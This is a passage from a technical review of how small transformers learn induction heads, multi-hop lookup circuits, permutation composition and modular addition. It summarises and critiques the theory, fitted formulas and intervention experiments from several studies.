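### A threshold derived from theory

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derive how much data the first of the two heads needs. Their model is a single attention layer that has to output the previous token at every position. They start from a Gaussian prior over the weights, rather than following gradient descent, and ask which attention pattern is most probable after the model has seen $P$ training sequences of length $L$.

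The symmetry of the task reduces the candidates to mixtures of two patterns, uniform attention and attention to the previous token. Softmax weights sum to one, so a single number describes the mixture. Two terms determine its best value. To favour one position out of $L$, the softmax needs a score advantage that grows with $\ln L$, and the Gaussian prior penalises the square of that advantage. The benefit from fitting the data grows in proportion to $P/L$. The two balance when $P$ is of order $L \ln^2 L$, and the fuller approximation is

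$$P^* \approx \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{4\bar g_W}\,\frac{V}{V-1}\,L\ln^2 L\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4(V-1)}{\ln^2 L}\,\frac{\bar g_W}{\bar g_O}}\right)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\bar\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise, and $\bar g_W$ and $\bar g_O$ set the prior scale of the attention and output weights. By the leading term, going from sequences of 25 tokens to sequences of 50 roughly triples the number required.

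Near the threshold $P^*$, both uniform attention and copying are local optima. When the number of sequences $P$ passes $P^*$, the better of the two changes, so the solution jumps. In the main example this happens at about 300 sequences. Lavie and colleagues trained the model with Adam and also sampled its weights with a method that targets the Bayesian posterior. In both cases the measured attention followed the theory closely. In their plots, the predicted boundary also tracks the measured drop in loss, both when they vary the sequence length with a vocabulary of five tokens and when they vary the vocabulary size with sequences of 25 tokens. These results are strong evidence for the derived prediction, though they test it only in the paper's own model.

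With linear attention, which has no softmax, the theory predicts that the model first learns to average its context and then shifts gradually towards copying, instead of jumping. Trained models did this too. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax causes the jump and that no observable sign precedes it. Someone who knows the setup can still use their formula to calculate where the jump will occur.

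There are two obstacles to applying this to a language model. First, the jump occurs between runs as the amount of training data increases, rather than during a single run. Second, the model is given the previous token as its training target at every position, whereas in a language model a previous-token head reduces the loss only through the later head that reads its output. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model as the natural next step.

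### A formula fitted to language models

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that holds in real language models. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size and context length. They also included six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public model family with checkpoints from early in training.

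To detect an induction head, they fed each checkpoint a random sequence repeated twice and measured how much attention each token in the second copy paid to the token that had followed it in the first. They tracked the best head's score through training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. A regression on 35 models gave

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

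where $U$ is the number of updates before the head emerges, $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ is the context length. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that comes to about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about 35% but raises the number of tokens by about 30%, because each update now uses twice as many. Model size had no significant effect.

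The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of training tokens overstates the formula's accuracy. Both numbers are a count of updates multiplied by $B \times C$, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million across the models, so they would correlate well even if the predicted updates were rather rough. In a stricter test, cross-validation on the updates themselves, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation among models left out of the fit. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models with three random seeds for six settings. The formula comes within about 5% of the average for two of these settings, but with a batch of 16 and a context of 2,048, it predicts about 1,800 updates and the models took roughly 2,900.

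The formula was fitted, and no theory yet explains its exponents. *Position* notes that a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without showing what causes it. All the GPT-2 runs used the same peak learning rate and the same web corpus, so we don't know how the constant would change with either.

Context length appears to have the opposite effect to the one the proofs predict. Muşat and colleagues found that formation time grows with the square of the number of pairs in the prompt, and in the model of Wang, E and colleagues the plateau lengthens in proportion to sequence length. In the language models, the heads formed earlier when contexts were longer, at least when time is measured in updates. But each synthetic prompt in Muşat and colleagues' model contains only one question, whatever its length, whereas a longer stretch of ordinary text gives the model more words to predict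 and more repetitions to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these advantages outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right position.

They cite a study of associative recall in which longer contexts did delay learning, and saw hints of the same reversal at the longest contexts in some of their own runs. If that account is right, the formula holds only until the benefits of longer contexts level off. The quadratic law is still untested in language models, because a fair test would have to lengthen the context without adding useful training signal.

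### How much repetition the data need

The proofs rely on data in which copying helps predict the next token. In the sequences of Bietti and colleagues, for example, a trigger is always followed by the same token within a sequence. Ordinary text is much less regular, and Aoyama and colleagues measured how much regularity is enough for induction heads to form. They define frequency as the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context, and reliability as the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

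They trained 60 small models on artificial text sampled from the token-pair statistics of web text, each with a different combination of the two quantities. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was approximately

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.5, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.2 to form. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency in the fit, and no head formed at a reliability of 0.1, however common the repeats were. In a further experiment with fully synthetic data, heads formed near the boundary only when both a few tokens were very common, as in natural language, and the tokens fell into categories.

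Aoyama and colleagues' own measurements show that the boundary doesn't hold for real text. In 1,024-token stretches of their web corpus, the average frequency is 0.46 and the average reliability is 0.14. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.21, yet models trained on this text do develop induction heads. One possible reason is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all tokens. In real text, names and technical terms may repeat much more reliably than the average, and this could be enough to train the head. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether spreading repetition evenly is realistic.

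They also varied the share of 64-token passages in real text that contained a repeated pair. Raising the share made the head's score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when it began to rise. At the lowest share, no head formed. Forming the head therefore depends on repeated pairs in real text too, though the exact threshold is known only for artificial text.

### Which part forms first

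Experiments have not confirmed everything the proofs predict about the order in which the parts form. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-context Classification Task*, Reddy (2024) trained a minimal attention-only network to classify an item from labelled examples in the prompt. The induction head emerged abruptly. Reddy traced this to three nested scores that the network learns in sequence, each of which helps it learn the next. This sequence broadly resembles the chain in Muşat and colleagues' equations, although Reddy based the explanation on measurements of the trained network, not on a proof.

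Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, intervened during training to test how parts of the circuit depend on one another, because the order in which the parts appear doesn't prove dependence. Their prompts contained two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by one of the two images again. They clamped chosen activations, holding them at set values throughout training, so that part of the circuit behaved as if it had already formed while the rest kept learning. This let them separate three subcircuits whose interaction produces the sudden drop in loss. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the causal account in the proofs, but it used a small model and synthetic data.

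Gonon and colleagues reported that the two heads rose together. Muşat and colleagues derived that the second layer leads the first, but the two results may still be compatible because the lead was short in Muşat and colleagues' simulations.

The earliest predicted step, in which the output matrix learns to copy, is harder to observe with the usual measures. Attention scores don't measure it. Aoyama and colleagues also measured how much each head's output favours the correct next token, but while attention is uniform, even a head that copies perfectly passes on every token in the context, so its output doesn't favour the correct one. On their measures, attention and output improved at about the same time, and the model's accuracy improved slightly later. They didn't track previous-token heads, so their results on language models don't show which attention layer learned first.

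Bietti and colleagues could check the output memory directly because they knew which matrix in their two-layer model should hold it. In a language model, a researcher could test for it indirectly by taking early checkpoints, forcing a head that later becomes an induction head to attend to the right position, and checking whether its output already makes the right token more likely.

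## Which many-step circuits do trained transformers use?

Once the first layer has marked each token's predecessor, an induction head does one lookup. A longer chain of lookups could take one more layer per hop. But a transformer processes all positions at once, so it can also work on separate stretches of the chain in parallel and then join them, which takes far fewer layers. Researchers have found evidence of both methods, and of mixtures of the two, in trained models.

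### Four hops in five layers or in four

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define a $k$-hop version of the induction task. A hop leads from a letter to whatever followed that letter's previous occurrence. The next hop starts at the position just reached and looks further back from there. For a sequence $X$ and a position $i$,

$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\{j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\}, \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

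The answer is the letter at position $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$, or a blank if the chain runs out. In D E C D B C A B A, the hops from the last A reach B, C, D and E, at positions 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the four-hop answer is E. Two circuits could compute it:

| Layer | One hop per layer | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every position records the letter before it | The same |
| 2 | The last A retrieves B | The last A retrieves B, while B retrieves C, C retrieves D and D retrieves E |
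| 3 | The last A retrieves C | The last A gets C from B, while C gets E from D |
| 4 | The last A retrieves D | The last A gets E from C |
| 5 | The last A retrieves E | |

In the doubling column, B, C and D stand for the later occurrences of those letters. Each of these positions does its own lookups, so every result the last A retrieves in layers 3 and 4 already comes from earlier hops.

A transformer that follows one hop per layer uses $k+1$ layers to follow $k$ hops. Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer that uses $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers by repeatedly doubling the number of hops covered. For 16 hops, the first uses 17 layers and the second uses 6.

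### How closely trained models follow the doubling construction

To see what training produces, Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with two to six layers and four heads per layer. The inputs were random sequences of four letters, 100 tokens long, in which no letter came twice in a row. The first token gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16, so each model had to learn all the tasks together. Training lasted 100,000 steps, with new sequences at every step.

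| Layers | Most hops learned with small error | Most hops possible at one per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 (the most tested) | 5 |

The thresholds were fairly sharp. The three-layer model got fewer than 1% of letters wrong at one and two hops. Its error rose quickly beyond two hops, although the construction handles three hops with three layers. At 16 hops the four-layer model got 61% wrong, only somewhat better than the 75% expected from guessing among four letters.

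With four or more layers, these models did more than one hop per layer. Doubling both the number of heads and the embedding size also helped, about as much as adding a layer. Sanford and colleagues point out that their embeddings had more dimensions than the sequence had tokens, so a position may have been able to store much of the sequence and let an MLP do some of the work.

They therefore looked at the attention matrices. For each head, they measured how well its attention matrix $A$ matched a matrix $F_j$ that links every position to the one $j$ hops away:

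$$\langle A, F_j\rangle = \frac{\|A \odot F_j\|_F^2}{\|A\|_F\,\|F_j\|_F}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if every position puts all its attention on the position $j$ hops away.

In the trained six-layer model, on a 16-hop sequence, a first-layer head attended to the preceding token, as in the construction. The selected heads in layers 2 to 6 attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, whereas the construction's heads attend 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops away. The distances in the trained model grow with depth but don't double at each layer.

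The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the position a head attends to can already hold a result from further away. In the four-hop example, the last A attends only two hops away in layer 4, but it receives E because that position has already retrieved it. Sanford and colleagues interpret their four-layer model in much the same way. In their account, layers 2 and 3 both use one-hop attention to find the two-hop result, which layer 4 then uses to reach four hops. A six-layer circuit on the same plan would attend 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away, so only the 3 does not fit.

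This evidence is correlational, because Sanford and colleagues didn't replace any activations to see whether the answer changed. It comes from two models, one with four layers and one with six, and the scores were averages over ten sequences for each number of hops. Some heads had no fixed role. For example, one head in the sixth layer attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops away, depending on how many hops the prompt required. When the four-layer model failed at 16 hops, none of its deeper heads strongly matched any of the useful distances.

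The comparison checks the trained model's circuit against a hand-written construction rather than a theory of training. Sanford and colleagues don't explain why gradient descent finds something similar to that construction.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer with six layers and one head per layer to find paths in trees. The model relied mainly on one hop per layer. Each prompt listed the edges of a random 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal leaf and the root. The model had to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

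Choosing a branch at each fork is hard because only one leads to the goal. The model instead works backwards from the goal, since every node has just one parent. The first layer copies each edge's upper node to the position of its lower node, and copies the goal to the current position. The heads that follow, which Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads, each look up the parent of the node reached so far. The five layers after the first can therefore climb five edges.

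Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, a form of patching that replaces an activation with one from another input that should carry the same information if the hypothesis is right. They predicted that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. To test layer 4, for example, they took two trees with the same node three edges above the goal and replaced the head's output on one with its output on the other. With these substitutions, the model kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is much stronger evidence than an attention pattern, because performance would have dropped if the model had needed other information that the substitutions removed.

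The hypothesis failed in the last two layers when the path was longer, where the same substitutions led to confident wrong predictions. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the model prepares for long paths by running more backward chains at other positions, each from a different node, and merges the pieces at the final position. They call these positions register tokens because they act as working memory. If that isn't enough, the model falls back on a heuristic that checks whether the current node's children are leaves.

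The model merges chains in parallel, as in doubling, but each chain still advances one edge per layer. So the same model can follow a short path one edge per layer and combine several chains on a long one.

### Composing permutations

Some tasks have too many steps for a transformer to do one per layer. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to read sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and output the arrangement after each permutation. Applying one permutation per layer would take about a hundred layers.

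Permutations are associative, so a model can also combine neighbours first, as in $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. If each layer joins two adjacent blocks, a position holds the product of the last 2 permutations after one layer, the last 4 after two and the last 8 after three. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. This resembles a construction from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that updates its state with each input symbol, and the "shortcut" computes that state in far fewer layers than there are symbols. Unlike the stored associations that let a language model skip a hop, this kind of shortcut gives the exact answer, because regrouping the steps doesn't change the result. The construction proves only that such a solution exists.

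Li and colleagues tested whether trained models use the associative algorithm, mostly with 160-million-parameter Pythia models but also with other sizes and with GPT-2 models. They ran a model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first permutation. They then restored the original activations at one layer of the altered run, for all positions up to some point, and checked whether the original answer returned. If a model applied one permutation per layer, information about the first permutation would move one position to the right in each layer, so they would have to restore one more position at each layer. With the associative algorithm, the number of positions to restore would double with each layer.

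It grew exponentially in the trained models. The share of arrangements that small classifiers trained on the activations could identify also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

Some models learned a second algorithm that uses parity. A permutation is even or odd according to whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. These models first computed the parity of the running product, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used the associative method to identify the product among the remaining half. Their early layers contained heads that attended to the odd permutations. When the first permutation was replaced with one of opposite parity, restoring part of the prefix could recover everything about the answer except its parity.

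These models learned a parity function, unlike the transformers that fail on PARITY. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues supplied the correct arrangement after every permutation, so the models could learn from short prefixes before long ones.

Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could learn different ones. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while Pythia models tended to learn the plain associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity version if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by training models on another task first. Training on parity led to the parity version, even in pretrained Pythia models. Training on next-token prediction in artificial documents with topics always led new models to the plain algorithm. The difference matters even when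 both models do well on the training lengths, because the plain algorithm usually worked on longer sequences.

Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm, so a more complicated mechanism could produce the same patterns. Still, the steering results are a problem for any theory that predicts a single circuit from the task alone, since the same task and architecture led to both algorithms.

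### Two hops among distractors

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied one chained task in a small transformer, a reduced model of its training, and pretrained language models. Each synthetic prompt contained five separate two-hop chains, each linking a source to a bridge and the bridge to an end. The chains could interleave, but each chain's first link always came before its second. The prompt finished with one of the sources, and the model had to give the matching end. The links were new in every prompt.

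The transformer had three layers with one head each. Skipping its MLPs made almost no difference to its accuracy, so Guo and colleagues focused on attention. For about the first 400 steps, the model slowly learned to pick an end at random, which is right one time in five. Around step 800 its accuracy rose abruptly, and it went on to solve the task almost perfectly.

**The guessing stage.** Random guessing needs a circuit too, because the model has to distinguish ends from bridges. In the earlier example of John and Mary, the bridges football and chess each appear as the second word of one link and the first word of another, while the ends Sunday and Monday appear only as second words. In the second layer, each link's second word collects all the first words before it. In the third, the query attends equally to all the second words, and each adds a positive score for itself and negative scores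 for the first words it has collected. Football gains a positive score as a second word and loses it as a first word. Sunday and Monday keep their positive scores, and the model has no way to choose between them.

Guo and colleagues checked this by passing the end tokens' contributions through the readout. At step 400, an average end token raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of earlier bridges by 1.55. It had almost no effect on later bridges, as the explanation requires. However, their account of the first layer at this stage is inconsistent. In the main text, the second word of each link attends to the first, but in the appendix, attention is uniform at step 400. So it's unclear whether the first part of the final circuit was already in place before the jump.

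After the jump, the model's final circuit used one hop per layer. The first layer copied each link's first word to the position of its second word. In the second layer, the query attended to the bridge whose source matched it, and in the third it used that bridge to find the end. Guo and colleagues contrast this with the two-hop version of Sanford and colleagues' construction, in which the end retrieves its own source in the second layer and the query then matches that source directly. The attention maps are evidence for one hop per layer because they show the query doing the second-layer lookup.

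Guo and colleagues describe this as a preference for the sequential circuit over the doubling circuit, which is more efficient in theory. But both circuits take three layers for two hops, so doubling had no advantage here.

**The reduced model.** To explain the jump, they replaced the sequential circuit with three numbers. $\alpha$ controls the copying in the first layer, $\beta$ the search for the bridge and $\gamma$ the search for the end. With $S(u,M) = e^u/(e^u+M)$ as an approximation to the softmax, the strengths of the three steps are

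$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N)$$

and the loss is $-\log S(30\,w_3, V)$, where $N$ is the sequence length and $V$ the vocabulary size. Each step depends on the ones before it. If all three numbers start at zero, only $\gamma$ has a gradient, and that gradient contains the factor $w_1w_2$. With the paper's sequence length of 23, the factor is about 0.0009. Learning therefore starts very slowly and speeds up as the three numbers strengthen one another, much as in Muşat and colleagues' equations for a single induction head.

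In simulations of the reduced model, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then dropped as all three numbers rose together. The early, gradual improvement disappeared, as expected from a model with no guessing circuit. Guo and colleagues conclude that the guessing circuit causes the slow phase and the sequential circuit causes the jump. The simulation shows that the sequential circuit alone is enough to produce a jump, but not whether guessing helps or delays that circuit in the transformer. Testing that would require intervening during the transformer's training. The researchers also built the reduced model after working out the circuit, and simulated its training instead of proving that it converges.

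**Pretrained language models.** Guo and colleagues then wrote two-hop prompts in ordinary language, with invented names for species and places. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability that Llama2-7B assigned to the right answer, and the model rated the end of the distracting chain about as likely. This looks like the small model's guessing stage. They reasoned that if fine-tuning taught Llama the sequential circuit, the number of distractors should no longer matter, because the model would follow only the query's chain.

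Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 prompts with one distractor each. The model then gave the right answer a high probability with up to four distractors, as predicted. This is a fairly good behavioural check because the prediction went beyond the fine-tuning data, and it is evidence that Llama learned to follow the links. But the doubling circuit would also ignore any number of distractors, and Guo and colleagues didn't examine Llama's attention heads, so the result doesn't show how the model divides the links among its layers.

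With one distractor, three other pretrained models behaved much like Llama2-7B. As the number of distractors rose, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured the right answer over the wrong ones more clearly, and OLMo-7B did so less clearly. Guo and colleagues suggest that Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are close to the jump. Confirming this would require checkpoints from their pretraining.

### Telling the circuits apart

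Counting layers is the easiest way to narrow down the possibilities. A four-layer model that solves every four-hop chain can't be using one hop per layer from a single starting point. It isn't necessarily doubling either, because the order of the links matters. In the sequence B C D E C D A B A, the link from C to D comes after both of its neighbours in the chain, B to C and D to E. In layer 2, its position can collect both of them and so hold everything from B to E. In the same layer, the last A retrieves B, which it can use in layer 3 to find that position and read off E, four hops away.

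Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*, calculate the most hops that $L$ layers can handle under their rules for how information spreads between positions. This maximum lies between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$, depending on the order of the links. For four layers, it is between 7 and 13. Sanford and colleagues' construction can handle at most $2^{L-1}-1$ hops. Tian and colleagues report that a trained three-layer model with a large enough hidden dimension reached the predicted maximum.

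If a model has five or more layers, either circuit can do four hops, so the layer count no longer distinguishes them. Reading information from activations may not distinguish them either. All positions share the same weights, so in D E C D B C A B A the later C could follow its own chain to E by layer 3 under both circuits. The circuits differ in whether the last A uses that result.

Patching could distinguish the doubling circuit from the sequential one. The experiment would use a second prompt, identical except that F replaces E, and copy the activation at the later C, after layer 3, from the second prompt into the first. In the doubling circuit, the last A reads the answer from that position in layer 4, so the answer should change to F. In the sequential circuit, the last A has already read from that position and reads from D next, so the answer should still be E.

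The sequence models of Sanford and colleagues don't suit this test because they had to handle up to 16 hops with at most six layers, too few for one hop per layer. Guo and colleagues' two-hop model had just enough layers for either circuit. To find out which circuit gradient descent tends to produce when both fit, someone would have to train models with at least five layers on four hops alone, then apply the patch.

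## How does a trained model combine lookup with arithmetic?

The circuits described so far chain operations of one kind, such as one lookup after another. Exoo and colleagues trained a model to combine lookup with arithmetic. Each prompt assigns numbers to letters, such as b=17, and then gives a sum to compute, such as b+19. Attention heads can look up b, but adding the numbers modulo a fixed number requires a nonlinear function, which an MLP can provide. Exoo and colleagues worked out the circuit of an ordinarily trained transformer, followed its parts through training, and proved how one of those parts could form.

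### The task and the held-out cases

All sums are modulo 59, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 58. For instance, 50+19 is 10. A prompt has 16 tokens. It starts with assignments to some of the 12 letters, with padding scattered among them so that the model can't rely on fixed positions. It ends with the sum, written with the plus sign first, as in "+ b 19 =". Each operand can be a letter or a number, and the model gives its answer at the = token.

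The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and an MLP in the second layer only. Exoo and colleagues left out the first MLP because the task didn't need it. They also left out layer normalisation and constant terms, to make the circuit easier to find. They trained all the weights together with AdamW on freshly generated prompts.

The training data excluded two kinds of case. About 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs never appeared in any form. If 1+3 was excluded, for example, the model also never saw a prompt that set c=1 and asked for c+3. The training data also excluded a few letters from one of the two operand slots, so the model might see 14+b but never b+14.

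The trained model got over 98% of test sums right, whether they contained zero, one or two letters. Its accuracy was 99.4% on the withheld number pairs and 99.6% on letters in a new slot.

In further runs of 30,000 steps each, Exoo and colleagues varied the training data. A model had to train on about 25% of the number pairs, or some 870, before it could add all plain numbers. To handle sums of two letters, it needed at least about one such prompt for every five prompts with plain numbers.

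### One prompt through the circuit

Suppose the prompt, without padding, is "b 17 c 42 + b 19 =". In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the letter before it and copies a marker for that letter, so the position of 17 carries a marker for b and the position of 42 carries one for c. The = token attends to the two operands and also picks up a marker for b.

In the second layer, an attention head attends from the = token to 17, the number with a matching marker. It also attends directly to 19, which needs no lookup. The head copies both numbers to the = token, where the residual stream then contains roughly the sum of a vector for 17 and a vector for 19. The MLP turns this sum into a high score for 36.

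The lookup is an induction head whose copied number goes to the MLP instead of becoming the prediction. Its first half also has different weights from the previous-token head in the proofs. Bietti and colleagues' version is a matrix that pairs each position with the one before it, whereas this model combines several weaker tendencies. Numbers attend more to letters, and so do the early positions, where the assignments are. Scores between positions also tend to rise towards the right, which favours the most recent letter.

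The positional preference is strict only if we ignore the position two places back, which can never hold a letter in this format. The model has therefore learned a rule for finding the previous letter that depends on the prompt layout. The head does the same job as the matrix in the proofs, but would match it only partially if the two were compared.

Exoo and colleagues tested the second half of the circuit in several ways. The vector entering the MLP pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the two copied numbers, but the match was much weaker when they shuffled the numbers. The vector was also nearly the same for "+ 3 4 =" as for a prompt in which letters stood for 3 and 4. Linear classifiers could read the answer from the residual stream after the MLP but not before it.

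The strongest test ran the addition circuit alone, feeding the sum of two copied numbers straight into the MLP. The circuit made only two errors on 3,481 pairs (99.94% accuracy), which included pairs absent from the model's training data. The similarity between the vectors suggests that sums with letters use the same circuit. Patching the vector from one kind of prompt into the other would test this more directly.

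### Adding numbers with waves

Before Exoo and colleagues combined addition with lookup, other researchers had worked out how networks do modular addition by itself. The networks usually represent each number $n$ as an angle, $2\pi kn/N$, where $N$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around at $N$ because angles repeat after a full circle. The sines and cosines of these angles are called Fourier features.

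To add the angles, the network needs products of waves, as in the identity

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

Attention has only summed the vectors for the two numbers, but a nonlinear MLP can supply the products, because squaring $u+v$ gives the term $2uv$. The network can then score each candidate answer $q$ by $\cos(2\pi k(n+m-q)/N)$, which is highest when $q$ is correct.

One frequency isn't enough in practice. With $N=59$, the right answer scores 1, and the closest wrong answers score 0.994. Adding several frequencies widens the gap, because all the waves peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

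*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The model relied on only five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five waves at those frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping those five and removing everything else reduced it by 70%. These interventions show that the model needs the waves and that most of the rest of its output slightly hurt its performance.

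Could one write the solution down by hand? Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a two-layer network whose neurons square their input. For the numbers $n$ and $m$, the neuron with frequency $k$ receives

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{p} + \varphi_1\Big) + \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k m}{p} + \varphi_2\Big)$$

where $p$ is the modulus. After squaring, it contributes to the score of answer $q$ through a third wave, with phase $\varphi_3$. If $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$ in every neuron, the useful waves line up at $q=n+m$. The phases are otherwise random, so the unwanted terms cancel when the network has enough neurons. In networks that Gromov trained, the value of $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent.

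Exoo and colleagues compared the inputs to their MLP neurons with this formula. They report a near-perfect match and show it for one neuron, with frequency 11.

### A worked example with five numbers

For their proof, Exoo and colleagues used an idealised MLP with complex numbers, adapted from Gromov. Let $\omega = e^{2\pi i/N}$, so that multiplying by $\omega$ is a turn of one $N$th of a circle. When the MLP receives the numbers $n$ and $m$ with equal weight, its score for answer $k$ is

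$$M_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \omega^{-jk}\big(\omega^{jn}+\omega^{jm}\big)^2$$

Here $j$ runs over the frequencies. Take $N=5$, $n=1$ and $m=3$. The square expands to

$$\big(\omega^{j}+\omega^{3j}\big)^2 = \omega^{2j} + \omega^{6j} + 2\,\omega^{4j}$$

Multiplying by $\omega^{-jk}$ and averaging over $j$ keeps a term only if its total exponent is a multiple of 5. The last term remains when $k=4$, so the right answer, 4, scores 2. The first term remains when $k=2$, and the second when $k=1$, since 6 is 1 modulo 5, so answers 2 and 1 score 1 each. Answers 0 and 3 score 0. If the readout multiplies the scores by 10, answer 4 gets a probability of 0.9999.

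The two side scores belong to 1+1 and 3+3, and come from squaring each number's wave separately. In Gromov's network, each number has its own input weights, so $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ can differ, and random differences between them make the side scores cancel. The transformer's second layer copies both numbers with the same output-value matrix, so they have to share a phase and the side scores don't cancel. The right answer still gets the highest score because its term in the square has a coefficient of 2.

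### How training arrives at the waves

Small networks often learn modular addition by grokking, which means they fit the training examples early and generalise only much later. To see what happens in between, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, quantities that track how far a circuit has formed. They measured the loss after removing everything but the five key frequencies from the output, and the training loss after removing only those five.

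For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the transformer memorised its examples without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the first measure began to fall and the second rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The model was therefore already moving to the wave solution. The test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) removed the memorised solution.

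Computing these measures requires knowing which frequencies the model ends up with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could describe the transition in detail but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

They also found that their transformers didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Gromov, however, saw the two-layer network grok under plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss and no regularisation. Adding regularisation made it grok sooner and with less data. He also found that generalisation takes so long near the minimum amount of data that the exact minimum is hard to measure. The same could be true of the 25% threshold in Exoo and colleagues' runs, since they stopped each run at 30,000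 steps.

None of this explains why gradient descent should produce waves with matching phases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a theory of this for a two-layer network in which the two numbers share their input weights. Consider one neuron and one frequency. Let the input wave have magnitude $\alpha$ and phase $\phi$, and the output wave magnitude $\beta$ and phase $\psi$. Gromov's condition now becomes $2\phi=\psi$, so $D = 2\phi-\psi$ measures the misalignment. While the weights are small, they change approximately as follows:

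$$\dot\alpha = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \dot\beta = p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \dot D = -p\Big(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D$$

(The last equation also appears in the paper with a minus sign inside the bracket, but only the plus sign agrees with the rest of the derivation.)

The third equation makes $D$ shrink towards zero, and the first two make the waves grow once $D$ is below 90 degrees, so growth and alignment reinforce each other. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start equal, $\sin D$ has dropped to 1/14 of its initial value by the time $\beta$ has doubled, so the phases can line up while the weights are still tiny.

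A neuron normally starts with a mixture of all the frequencies. Early in training, the frequencies don't affect one another, so each grows at its own rate. He et al. prove that if all the magnitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency dominates.

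Finally, suppose that the neurons cover every frequency equally, with similar magnitudes and evenly spread phases. The network's output then has a main peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high, at $2x$ and $2y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two inputs. This is the same pattern as in the five-number example.

The training proofs assume that neurons square their input, that the network is trained on every number pair, and that the starting weights are small. They cover only an initial stage, in which the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. They therefore explain how a neuron settles on a frequency and aligns its phases, but they don't cover training through to a low loss.

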